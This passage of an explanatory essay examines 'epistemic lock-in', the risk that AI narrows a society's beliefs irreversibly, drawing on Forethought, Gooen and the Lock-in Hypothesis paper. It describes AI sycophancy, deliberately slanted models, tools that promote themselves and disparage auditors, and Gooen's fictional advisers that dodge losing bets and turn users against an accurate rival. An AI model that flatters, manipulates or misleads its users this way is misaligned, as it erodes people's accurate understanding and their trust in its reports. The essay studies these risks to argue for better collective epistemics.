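# Epistemic lock-in during the transition to transformative AI, and the case for investing in collective epistemics

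## What is epistemic lock-in, and where does the worry come from?

Epistemic lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of beliefs a society may end up with, or the ways of forming beliefs it may come to trust, and that is unlikely to be reversed. The idea belongs to a small body of writing on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject worry that AI could settle much of what people believe within a few decades, and that nobody would be well placed to notice what it had settled wrongly.

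These writers have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically important work and has effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. Some of them write "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and mean roughly the same thing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on whether such AI would make very stable institutions possible, assumes a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

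Collective epistemics are the ways a society finds things out, checks claims, spreads them and uses them in decisions. A drug trial is part of this, and so are the journalist who reports the trial, the search engine that puts the report in front of a patient, and the agency that decides whether to pay for the drug. A society can employ brilliant researchers and still do it badly. Lukas Finnveden, writing alone in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), thinks that present-day societies do it significantly worse than they could, because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

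AI is starting to take on the work of producing and communicating knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "epistemic agents" that select what information people receive, often in place of a search engine, and give them specialised advice. Finnveden expects AI eventually to automate both producing knowledge and communicating it. The worry about lock-in starts here, because a society that had handed over both would also be relying on AI to check whether AI had got things right.

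### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Most later writers use the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterward, when far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who is far better informed than anyone alive, has watched millions of civilisations like this one, and treats only truly unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance. How certain the society's own members feel is irrelevant, and they may be perfectly sure of their opinions both before and after the event.

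Suppose a society is debating whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. It might conclude that none do, that all advanced ones do, or that only certain designs do, or it might never agree. An observer gives each of these four outcomes a probability of 25%. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome, so the observer starts with 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Then nearly everyone starts consulting the same AI adviser, which says that no AI system has such experiences, and rival advisers attract few users. The observer now gives that outcome 85% and each of the other three 5%. Entropy falls to (0.85 × 0.23) + (3 × 0.05 × 4.32) ≈ 0.85 bits, so more than half of the uncertainty is gone.

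These invented figures meet the definition even though a 15% chance of some other ending remains. They would also meet it if the adviser were right, since a society that reached the correct answer through decades of good research would show the same drop. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their definition does not distinguish people who rashly fix their current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind, but stays open to doing so.

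A fall in uncertainty could also reverse, so the authors define "global value lock-in" as an event that narrows the set of values powerful actors hold and makes it very unlikely that any powerful actor will later adopt values from outside that smaller set. Epistemic lock-in is the same kind of event, but for beliefs and trusted methods instead of values.

Many people take "lock-in" to mean something stronger, that a belief can no longer change at all. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A religious zealot with the technology to edit his own mind might choose to be certain that his religion is true, so that no evidence could rationally change his mind. He would then assign his belief a probability of 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a belief H after seeing evidence E as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). If P(H) is 1, then P(E)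 equals P(E|H), so the result is 1 whatever the evidence.

In the example of the single adviser, by contrast, everyone is still able to think again and could switch to a rival tomorrow, but the observer expects that few will. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves ability out of its definition for a reason. It objects to the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which ties lock-in to features that are almost impossible to change. Applying that definition requires saying who has which options, which is hard when a society contains minds that somebody built to dislike the change. Most claims about epistemic lock-in need only the looser sense. Evidence that people can still change their minds therefore refutes only the strict version, and refuting the looser one would require knowing how many people will.

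MacAskill would rather drop the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state with no exit, and some of the cases he cares about most involve rulers who could change their society at any time but won't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists works no better. A loose test of persistence includes things nobody would call lock-in, and a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but points out that it amounts to a large amount of predictable path-dependence and has no sharp boundary, since it relies on the vague words "notable" and "significant".

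So he writes of "persistent path-dependence" instead, and sets three conditions: the effect could easily have failed to occur; it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful part of civilisation's whole future; and it changes how good one should expect that future to be. The last condition excludes many mistaken beliefs. A mistake about the date of a battle, for example, might arise by accident and survive for ever, but it would make almost no difference to how good the future is. A mistake about whether digital minds can suffer could meet the condition, because it could affect how people treat billions of them.

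A belief can also have such an effect without lasting long. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, a 2026 Forethought article, lists decisions that people may have to make during the transition to advanced AI, including whether to grant AI systems rights and how to divide the resources of space. If people held a false belief for thirty years and made those decisions during that time, later correction might come too late to undo them. This makes the case for concern easier to defend, because it does not require showing that beliefs can stay fixed for millennia.

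### What might become fixed

In the simplest case, a whole society accepts one wrong answer. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) describes the harm this could do in the case of digital minds, where people might hand the universe over to minds that are not conscious or deny decent treatment to conscious ones.

Beliefs can lock in even when people disagree. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines people permanently attaching themselves to rival AI advisers, each with its own worldview. People might disagree more than they do now, yet an observer could easily predict what each camp would believe in fifty years. A wide range of opinions is therefore poor evidence that those opinions are still open to change.

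People may also get stuck with a source or method they rely on. Forethought uses the term trust lock-in for a tool or source that keeps people's trust because it is established and recommends itself, whether or not it deserves that trust. People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption increases trust, so a mediocre product that arrives early may hold its place against better ones. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because ordinary commercial incentives would lead a company to have its product promote itself and disparage its rivals. This form of lock-in looks more dangerous than a single false belief, because people who trust a bad method will use it to judge the alternatives. Finnveden (2024) likewise argues in *Project ideas* that once a society's epistemics are bad enough, its people may lack the judgement to switch to something better.

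A related danger is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool leads its users away from the truth without their noticing. This is most likely where there is no ground truth, meaning no independent check on whether an answer was right. A weather forecaster gets such a check every day, but someone who uses AI to clarify a philosophical concept may never get one, and can easily mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one. Misalignment and wide trust can occur separately, but a tool with both is more dangerous because its users have no reason to look for errors and no way to find them.

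Fixed beliefs might also divide a society by rank. In a footnote, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* raises the possibility of elites who keep very good epistemics for themselves and keep everyone else's understanding distorted indefinitely for their own ends. Forethought describes a milder process with a similar result, which it calls epistemic power concentration. Whoever has the best tools uses better information to gain money or political success, then uses those gains to stay ahead. The people at the top need not hold any false beliefs, so this type of lock-in overlaps heavily with older worries about concentrated power.

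Finally, the locked-in state could be a good one. Forethought uses the term "epistemic flourishing" for a state in which finding out the truth is easier than lying and most people's picture of the world is roughly accurate. Like a bad state, it might sustain itself, because people with good information and reasoning tools are better able to recognise what would improve their reasoning further. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example. It is still debatable whether we should want to lock in anything, even this. *AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer for institutions, which is to make them resistant to all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The equivalent for beliefs would be to entrench the habit of checking claims while leaving the conclusions open to revision.

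### Beliefs and values

Beliefs are about how things are and can be true or false, while values are about what someone wants or thinks right. Most writing on lock-in has been about value lock-in, which is the same narrowing applied to the goals and moral views of those who hold power. Either kind of lock-in can happen without the other. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that would keep learning facts about the world while their goals stayed fixed for millions of years. Conversely, people with decent and flexible values might act on a factual mistake for generations.

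Gooen thinks epistemic lock-in matters more than value lock-in, because he expects epistemics to change values more than values change epistemics. He gives no evidence for this expectation, which appears in a list of closing questions after a piece he labels speculative fiction. Finnveden offers some support for it, arguing that better epistemic abilities would improve moral thinking because people could picture the real consequences of a moral principle and learn which facts underlie a moral disagreement. If many moral disputes rest on factual ones, locking in false beliefs about the facts would also lock in mistaken moral views.

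But values also influence what people believe. In Finnveden's example of how people might lock in a view, someone finds certain opinions reprehensible and asks an AI assistant to protect them from ever being persuaded of those opinions, some of which may be correct. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that an institution determined to preserve its values could, as an extreme measure, forbid any reasoning that might shift them. This would halt progress in philosophy, so locking in values would lock in beliefs too. Gooen's ranking may still be right on balance, but nobody has measured the two effects against each other, and he asks where the line between values and epistemics lies. That line is hard to draw under MacAskill's usage, which counts a recipe for how one's values should change on reflection as part of those values, because such a recipe is at least partly a method for finding things out.

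### Where the idea came from

The idea combines two lines of thought, one about persuasion and one about stability. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an early piece on persuasion, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve alongside it, so that collective epistemics would deteriorate, but not massively. He thought even a small deterioration was worth knowing about, because a society that gets worse at noticing problems in general also gets worse at noticing the risks of AI. Beth Barnes took up the subject in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), and the 2024 Forethought overview lists both pieces as previous work. By 2022, researchers surveying the long-term effects of AI treated a society's epistemic processes as a separate area, alongside science, cooperation, power and values, and warned that persuasion tools could split the public into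 isolated communities.

The second line of inquiry concerned whether anything about a society could last. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel concluded that a stable, goal-directed AGI could feasibly fix its goals permanently. Holden Karnofsky had been arguing that this century could be the most important in history, in part because transformative AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called that part one of the two weakest in his case and described his own main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* then supplied the missing long argument. It dealt mostly with values, and with whether lock-in is feasible rather than likely.

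Finnveden brought the two lines together in *Project ideas* in January 2024, where the filtering assistant appears under the heading "Possibility of lock-in". Gooen used "epistemic lock-in" in a title in March 2025. He remarked that he could find a good deal of discussion of value lock-in among effective altruists, the movement in which most of these writers work, but very little of epistemic lock-in. He suspected this disparity was a mistake. Forethought's two 2026 articles used the worry to argue for building better tools early. These texts come from a small circle. Finnveden contributed to three of them and Forethought hosts most of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. They also differ on how bad things could get. Kokotajlo expected no huge shift in 2020, whereas *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* considers it "decently likely" that epistemics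 will become much better or much worse than they have ever been, even after allowing for forces that correct errors.

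## How could AI make beliefs hard to change within a few years?

Nobody has yet seen AI lock in a society's beliefs, so the case that it could do so rests on arguments about mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, finds robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but finds that the evidence for risks that depend on future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Epistemic lock-in depends on future capabilities, and most of the writing on it is theory.

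Hallgren (2026), in the draft paper *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, distinguishes failures that people can see and correct from failures in which a society loses the ability to recognise its mistake. He puts the 2008 financial crisis in the first group because, despite the enormous damage, people knew that something had gone wrong and changed the rules. A proposed mechanism for lock-in therefore has to explain why people would fail to notice an error, or would notice it and do nothing.

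### Assistants that filter out opposing views

Finnveden expects people to use AI personal assistants for many tasks, including choosing what information they see. This would be sensible if, as he also expects, AI becomes significantly better than humans at persuasion, since an assistant that screens out manipulation could be a crucial defence. It becomes a problem when a user asks for permanent protection from views they now find reprehensible, as in his example above.

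This could happen without the user wanting it. A religious or political community could press its members to adopt a filter that has this effect, whatever the policy's official purpose. A badly made filter could also do so by accident. Finnveden mentions in a footnote that defending against manipulation may be harder than manipulating. An assistant that cannot distinguish a manipulative argument from a good argument with an unwelcome conclusion would block both to be safe.

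Filtering becomes lock-in only if three conditions hold. The assistant has to obey the user's request to filter, though its developer could train it to refuse or to occasionally remind the user what it is hiding. The filter has to cover nearly everything the user reads and hears. And the user has to leave the instruction in place for decades.

That last condition could hold even though it looks weaker than the others. People can switch off a filter they switched on, and they do abandon much deeper commitments, including their religions. But they usually do so because something prompts them, such as a book or a friend's question, and a thorough filter removes those prompts. A community that insists on the filter might also treat members worse if they switch it off.

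Information is harder to filter at work than in free time, since colleagues may not share the user's opinions. But Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that people's information bubbles tend to resemble their colleagues'. An institution could therefore end up with a distorted picture of the world without adopting a filter itself, and it would have no mandate to change what its employees do. This seems plausible for a campaign office but much less so for a large hospital.

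It is also uncertain how many people would want such protection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that many might, because people may accept only reflection that cannot overturn their starting beliefs. Today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. AI models would also shield some people without being asked, because they are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy among the harms that AI persuasion can do unintentionally.

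Even an honest assistant could harden a mistaken view. Finnveden proposes tools that search a user's beliefs for contradictions, but he warns, crediting Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse, that someone who firmly believes one conspiracy theory can often make their beliefs consistent only by believing in more conspiracies. A tool that rewarded consistency would push this person further from the truth, and they would feel that they had thought things through.

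### Early tools that keep their users

Trust lock-in can happen in a mundane way, when a mediocre product arrives early and keeps its place. Forethought thinks this version is perhaps the more likely one. In a more sinister version, someone with an agenda builds a seemingly neutral aid to judgement and uses it to manipulate people.

Automated research and development could make both happen quickly. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible builders tend to have more of. Once AI does most of the development work, builders will be limited mainly by computing power, which responsible and irresponsible builders can both get. A rich partisan could then launch a polished fact-checking service as fast as a university could.

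People abandon bad software when they can tell that something else is better, so a mediocre tool is more likely to last where quality is hard to judge. Forethought worries less about forecasting tools because they build up a record of hits and misses, which lets users recognize a better newcomer. Tools that assess contested political claims have no comparable record, and a user wondering whether to switch may ask the tool they already use.

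Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of users have a better tool, and each year a tenth of all users reconsider their choice. If they all judge on merit and 80% of them pick the better tool, its share after t years is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.9ᵗ, which reaches half in about eight years. Now suppose three quarters of those who reconsider ask their current tool for advice and stay with it. Only 2.5% of users then judge on merit each year, so the better tool's share is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.975ᵗ, which takes more than thirty years to reach half.

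In this example, self-recommendation delays the better tool, but the tool still reaches an 80% share eventually. Permanent lock-in would require the number of people who judge tools on merit to fall almost to zero. A delay of a few decades could still be very harmful if people settled the rights of digital minds in the meantime.

Finnveden gives two further reasons why timing matters. First, a reputation takes a long time to earn, so whoever fills a niche first may gain a semi-permanent advantage from their longer history. The second reason is what he calls a veil of ignorance. Nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support on many controversies, so people on both sides might agree in advance to give such a method some weight. Once people know which side it supports, the other side has a motive to deny that it is reliable. If a better tool arrived after that, users would already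 have decided which answers they were willing to accept from it.

Forethought proposes open auditing as protection, which would let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves. In the example above, audits would raise the share of people who judge on merit, but only if users trusted the auditors. The makers of a partisan tool would have a strong commercial incentive to disparage those auditors.

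### Judgement that reinforces itself

A more general point underlies the argument about tools. Forethought argues that if good judgement helps people improve their judgement further, and bad judgement hinders them, a small difference in the direction a society first takes could compound into a large one.

Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as historical cases of good epistemics reinforcing themselves. Its examples of bad epistemics reinforcing themselves include cults, which often require members to move into communal housing and cut contact with relatives and friends who question the group. It also cites Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. When a doctrine explains criticism this way, criticism can leave believers more convinced.

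These examples show that such loops exist, but they are weak evidence of how strong the loops usually are, because anyone who looks for self-sustaining belief systems will find the ones that lasted. Most cults also stay small, inside a much larger society that disagrees with them and takes in people who leave.

The argument requires strong feedback loops. Suppose a society's judgement is one unit better than the historical norm. Over the next decade, feedback adds k units to this lead, while ordinary pressures that pull society back towards the norm remove c units. The lead is then 1 + k − c, so it grows only if k is larger than c. If c is larger, the effects of a good or bad start fade, even though the feedback is real.

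Forethought accepts that such corrective pressures exist but replies that they have depended on human effort and on people adapting at human speed. It argues that AI could supply the effort cheaply and change the environment faster than people adapt. In the terms used here, AI lowers c.

AI might also raise k. AI developers train new models partly on what older models have written, so both accurate and inaccurate content tend to produce more of the same. Marchal and colleagues describe a case in which one AI system reports a piece of news and other AI systems take in the report and spread it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* mathematically models a similar loop between chatbots and their users. Forethought describes a market loop in which early AI systems shape users' expectations, which then determine what kind of AI sells later.

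A shift in the balance is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured k or c for a society, so we can't say whether the balance will tip. AI could also strengthen correction, since the same cheap labour that writes dubious articles can check them. Forethought suspects that runaway change may be more likely to lead to bad judgement than to good. In its sketch of the bad case, people retreat into AI-made bubbles while institutions and regulators react too slowly. In the good case, speed matters less, and judgement improves because the origin of a claim is hard to fake.

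Finnveden's version of the argument is narrower and easier to defend. He thinks bad judgement is most likely to sustain itself on questions with few objective standards of correctness, including much of philosophy and ethics. People who had deliberated badly about morality might not agree that they had, and if they had to choose between methods, they might pick whichever one let them keep their current views. On such questions c is already small, because no event proves anyone wrong.

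People would also find it harder to recognise a better method if nobody around them still practised one. Marchal and colleagues warn of epistemic "monocultures", in which widespread reliance on AI favours certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. They also worry about "collective cognitive atrophy" as people come to depend on AI to process information for them. Yang and colleagues argue that persuasion, delegating thinking to AI, and feedback loops probably amplify one another. If so, estimates that treat each mechanism separately will understate their combined effect.

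### Being wrong at no cost

So far, accurate beliefs have helped people gain and keep influence. A company that misjudges its customers, for example, loses money. Finnveden points out that this pressure to be accurate could disappear if AI became capable enough for humans to hand over all their decisions to it. A company's owner could then hold false beliefs about the economy and still stay rich, because his AI systems would be making the decisions based on a more accurate picture.

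For this to happen, the systems would have to serve the owner faithfully and act on the truth, yet leave him with false beliefs, perhaps because he never asks or prefers a flattering answer. The handover would also have to be nearly complete, because an owner who overrules his systems based on a false belief still suffers the consequences. So this mechanism would probably start later than filtering or trust lock-in, which can work with much less capable AI.

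Finnveden says it is unclear how important the pressure has been in the past, and claims only that its importance is hard to rule out. He concedes in a footnote that accuracy and influence have been far from perfectly matched, since religions have spread while teaching many false beliefs, and have sometimes given the groups that adopted them a competitive advantage.

His religious example suggests a stronger objection. Competition mostly corrects beliefs about practical matters, which AI would be handling in this future. People have seldom lost a market or a war because they were wrong about which beings can suffer, so there may be little corrective pressure for AI to remove. A defender could answer that the pressure worked indirectly, because movements whose doctrines made them bad at farming or fighting tended to decline, and their moral errors declined with them. Nobody knows how often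 this happened, or how often the better moral ideas lost.

Losing the pressure would not fix any belief in place either, because an owner who suffers no consequences for being wrong can also change his mind freely, so his beliefs could drift. The mechanism matters mainly in combination with others. In the past, a group that filtered out all criticism or trusted a bad adviser would have fallen behind its rivals and perhaps learned from this, but with AI running its affairs, such a group might never fall behind.

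### Propaganda, surveillance and slanted models

The mechanisms so far don't require anyone to distort beliefs deliberately, but governments and companies have long tried to do so. Forethought cites Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, lobbying by the tobacco and sugar industries, campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, and CIA operations to spread confusion. It expects that some people will keep trying and that AI will probably give them better opportunities than their predecessors had.

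The most direct method is propaganda that AI writes in bulk and tailors to each reader. If developers then train new models on this material, the bias can become more entrenched. A subtler method is to slant the model itself, which could be especially effective with people who spend hours a day talking to an AI companion. Someone could also hide an awkward fact by exhausting people, either by burying it in technicalities or by publishing many very readable stories about something else.

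Slanted models look the most dangerous of these because they give so much control to so few people. If most people come to learn about the world through AI systems, whoever can adjust a few popular models can alter what millions of them read, which would be far easier than winning over thousands of journalists and teachers. Hallgren compares such control to owning all the roads, since the owner can decide which places are easy to reach without telling anyone where to go. Users would still see lively debate and might have no reason to suspect a slant.

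Several other researchers also worry about who controls the models. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI development contains mechanisms of hidden influence, which social dynamics can amplify, but that early intervention may reverse the results. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that authority could become concentrated in the companies that provide models. Such a company could also bias its models unintentionally. Forethought imagines a developer that uses something like its own profits as a training signal, without recognising how this could affect what the model tells people.

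States or private actors could use AI to monitor people's communications in much finer detail than human censors can, and punish anyone who seemed to hold the wrong views. Fear of punishment would first change what people say, but they may keep their beliefs. Surveillance would lock in beliefs only if it kept people silent until a generation had grown up without hearing the alternatives.

Both of the propaganda states on Forethought's list are gone, which is some reason to doubt that deliberate distortion lasts. Forethought agrees that people are not infinitely suggestible, and that foreign sources and plain facts limit how far beliefs can drift. But it argues that earlier regimes needed willing accomplices, and that the more they distorted the truth, the fewer people were willing to help and the more opposition they provoked. Automated systems could replace the accomplices. AI could also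 make it harder to reach foreign sources and check facts.

This addresses one reason such regimes fail, but not all of them. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, and a modern regime with rivals would still face that danger. Distorting information may also harm the people who do it. In one of Forethought's sketches, powerful companies and states easily manipulate the public, but their own AI systems learn from the same polluted information, so the companies and states also gradually lose track of what is happening. Forethought does not know whether this is more likely than a divided society in which elites keep accurate information for themselves. The difference matters a lot for lock-in, because badly informed rulers might make mistakes and lose power, while well-informed ones could keep everyone else uninformed for much longer.

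Forethought supports this part of its case with historical examples and argument, not with measured cases of AI distorting a whole society's beliefs. Experiments can test how far conversation with AI can move an individual's opinions.

### Gooen's scenario of rival advisers

Gooen combines several of these mechanisms in a piece of speculative fiction that he calls "incredibly rough". The story is set in 2028, and things go wrong even though humanity broadly succeeds at alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

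In the story, people choose AI advisers that suit their politics. Supporters of Donald Trump mostly use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT, which shares the biases of a fairly normal citizen. Some academics and hedge funds prefer DR-BAYSIAN (Gooen's spelling), which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Evaluations show that it is the most accurate, but hardly anyone cares. The public hates it for its controversial views, and DR-MAGA has become very good at teaching its users to distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

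People then start giving their advisers money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first and its backers make a decent profit. Its lead then shrinks because all the advisers come to agree about precise facts in the near future, and because the losing advisers develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant.

The first of these reasons is good news. Suppose DR-BAYSIAN correctly estimates that an event has a 70% chance of happening, while a rival estimates 50%. They trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price halfway between their estimates. DR-BAYSIAN buys at 60 cents and gains 10 cents on average. If the rival improves its estimate to 68%, the price rises to 69 cents and the average gain drops to 1 cent. DR-BAYSIAN's profit falls because the rival's users now have better information.

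The profit also disappears if the rival stops accepting bets that it would lose. An observer could not tell from the winnings alone whether the advisers were learning or avoiding such bets, and would have to count the bets that each adviser refused.

Some advisers in the story work out where this is heading and start competing for converts. Committed users are expensive to win over, so the advisers spend their money on people who have not yet chosen. Gooen compares this to religions competing for the last agnostics. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, are attached to one adviser. When transformative AI arrives, those who already have resources gain correspondingly more. Each camp hands its resources to its adviser, the advisers trade with one another, and the broad outline of the future becomes easy to predict.

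Gooen gives reasons for only some of this. He explains why the accurate adviser's lead would shrink, and the race for the undecided follows from how hard it is to persuade people who have already made up their minds. He assumes most of the rest, including that people choose advisers by political identity, that the most accurate adviser is also slow and disagreeable, that committed users never leave, and that most people have chosen before transformative AI arrives. He also assumes that wealth grows in proportion to existing wealth, however mistaken its owner is, which is essentially Finnveden's point that people can be wrong without suffering for it.

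The shakiest of these assumptions is that the accurate adviser would be unpopular. In Gooen's own story, the consulting firms Bain and McKinsey sell managers something a bit like DR-BAYSIAN with more confidence and fancier graphics, so there is some market for a more pleasant version. These products can also represent the views of the client's company, which undermines the benefit. Gooen treats the matter as open, and closes by asking how much of an advantage more honest AI systems will have in convincing people, and how possible it is for a system with strong epistemics to be unpopular.

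The ending also requires that no undecided people remain. New adults appear every year, so the race would end only if most children adopted their parents' adviser. Avoiding tests also takes continual effort, because a forecast for 2038 becomes a near-term question by 2037. An adviser that agreed with its rivals about the near future would have to keep conceding points or shift to claims that couldn't yet be tested, and its users would have to keep accepting this.

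A comparison from Forethought gives some support to the idea that rival advisers would drive people's views apart. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must end up close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities would let people take their thinking much further than anyone has so far. The comparison is about moral reflection, and it suits moral views better than factual ones, since the same piece of evidence can still bring people who disagree about a fact back into agreement.

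## Do loops between people and AI models narrow what people believe?

Gooen's advisers pull people into separate camps. Other researchers worry that a feedback loop between people and AI models will draw everyone towards the same opinions. A company trains a chatbot on what people write and on which answers they prefer. Users pick up some of their opinions from the chatbot and repeat them elsewhere, and the company trains the next version on what they now write and prefer. An opinion could become more common each time this loop repeats, without anyone finding new evidence for it.

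### People who count their own opinions twice

Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner model this worry mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number μ, such as how many months a new drug adds to a patient's life. In every round, each of the N agents makes one noisy observation of μ. The noise is independent and averages to zero, so anyone who kept averaging only their own observations would eventually find μ.

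Each agent has a private estimate μ̂, which is the average of its own observations, and a precision p, which measures how sure those observations entitle it to be. If the noise has variance σ², then t observations give a precision of t/σ². Each agent also has an aggregate belief ν̂, with precision q, that takes in what it has heard from others. Agents see only each other's aggregate beliefs. A trust weight w sets how much of another agent's claimed precision they accept, where 0 means ignoring that agent and 1 means taking its confidence at face value. Agent i then updates as follows:

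qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

ν̂ᵢ(t+1) = [pᵢ(t+1) μ̂ᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t) ν̂ⱼ(t)] / qᵢ(t+1)

The first line sums the confidence justified by an agent's own observations and the discounted confidence of everyone it listens to. The second averages the corresponding opinions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This would be sound if the sources were independent, but they aren't. The AI listens to each person with weight λ₁, and each person listens only to the AI, with weight λ₂. So part of what people hear from the AI is their own opinion, which they count as new evidence.

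Confidence that travels from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's aggregate belief converges on μ. If it is more than 1, the probability that it does so is zero. (The theorem as printed uses the symbol for the private estimate, which converges on μ whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix concerns the error in the aggregate belief, and the result holds for that.)

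With N = 101 and both weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. If people and the AI trust each other any more than this, the group never reaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues consider this a relatively weak condition, since people and the AI could each discount the other's confidence almost tenfold and still exceed the threshold.

A smaller case shows what goes wrong. Take one AI and two people, set both weights to 0.8, and measure precision in observations. The product is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28. In round 1 everyone claims one observation's worth of confidence. In round 2 each person has made two observations and adds 0.8 for what the AI claimed, which makes 2.8, while the AI adds 1.6 for the two people and reaches 3.6. In round 3 each person claims 3 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 5.88. Continuing in this way gives:

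| Round | One person's own observations | Observations by all three agents | Confidence each person claims, in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 72 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 476 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | about 26,400 |

Real evidence grows by the same amount every round, while claimed confidence eventually grows by about 13% a round. From round 5 onwards, each person claims more evidence than the whole group has gathered. If one of them found an independent source in round 20 that was as good as all 60 observations made so far, they would move only about a tenth of the way towards what it shows.

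However, the group's final belief need not be far off. In this example the typical error is about 0.15σ, the same as for a plain average of 47 observations. The group stops learning at a fairly good estimate, although it has made 150 observations by round 50 and could have kept improving. Higher trust would stop the learning sooner, on less evidence. The paper's subtitle, *Stagnation by Algorithm*, describes the result better than "false beliefs" does. The loop does most damage when early evidence is much worse than later evidence, for example if the first trials of the drug were badly run.

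### Trust, group size and outside evidence

The double counting looks naive, because people in the model never ask how much of the AI's confidence came from them. Qiu and colleagues defend it as a description of current practice, in which developers treat human feedback as though AI had not influenced it and users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party. But people would need to be only a little more careful to avoid lock-in. If both weights in the three-agent case fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the product would be 0.98 and everyone would eventually find the truth. They would still be far too confident, and in the long run each would claim about 85 observations for every one they had made.

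Group size is a bigger problem for the model. The product grows with N, so with fixed weights any large enough population gets locked in. In the case with 101 agents, a weight of 0.1 means that the AI gives 100 users the combined weight of ten fully reliable sources. The paper concedes in a footnote that people trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger, and that a poll of five million may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI instead gives the whole group a fixed total weight c, each person gets c/(N − 1), the product becomes cλ₂, and group size no longer matters. If the group then counts for as much as one person, lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The paper does not estimate either weight for a real chatbot, so we don't know whether any of them exceeds the threshold for lock-in.

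The appendix also lets the weights differ between people and change slowly. Lock-in still follows as long as the combined product stays above 1 by some margin. But if people lost enough trust to bring it below 1, old echoes would fade while observations kept accumulating, and the group would recover. Permanent lock-in in this model therefore depends on something like trust lock-in to keep people listening.

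New evidence does not help much in the model because each observation counts once while echoes multiply. Qiu and colleagues name two things that could counteract this: AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, and people's own fact-checking. They leave open how these would interact with the loop. Based on the model, a fact-check seems to help most when it makes someone trust the AI less. The echoes will outweigh a fact-check that only adds one more observation.

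### A hundred simulated people

The same paper also tests the loop with opinions in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays both 100 people and the authority they consult. The opinions concern four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views they are willing to have challenged. One topic is whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority reads the group's opinions and gives its own, then each simulated person revises theirs. Another model places every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

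On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a cancer diagnosis. Opinions on it began in two clusters and averaged about 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9. The paper reports the same pattern across eight runs.

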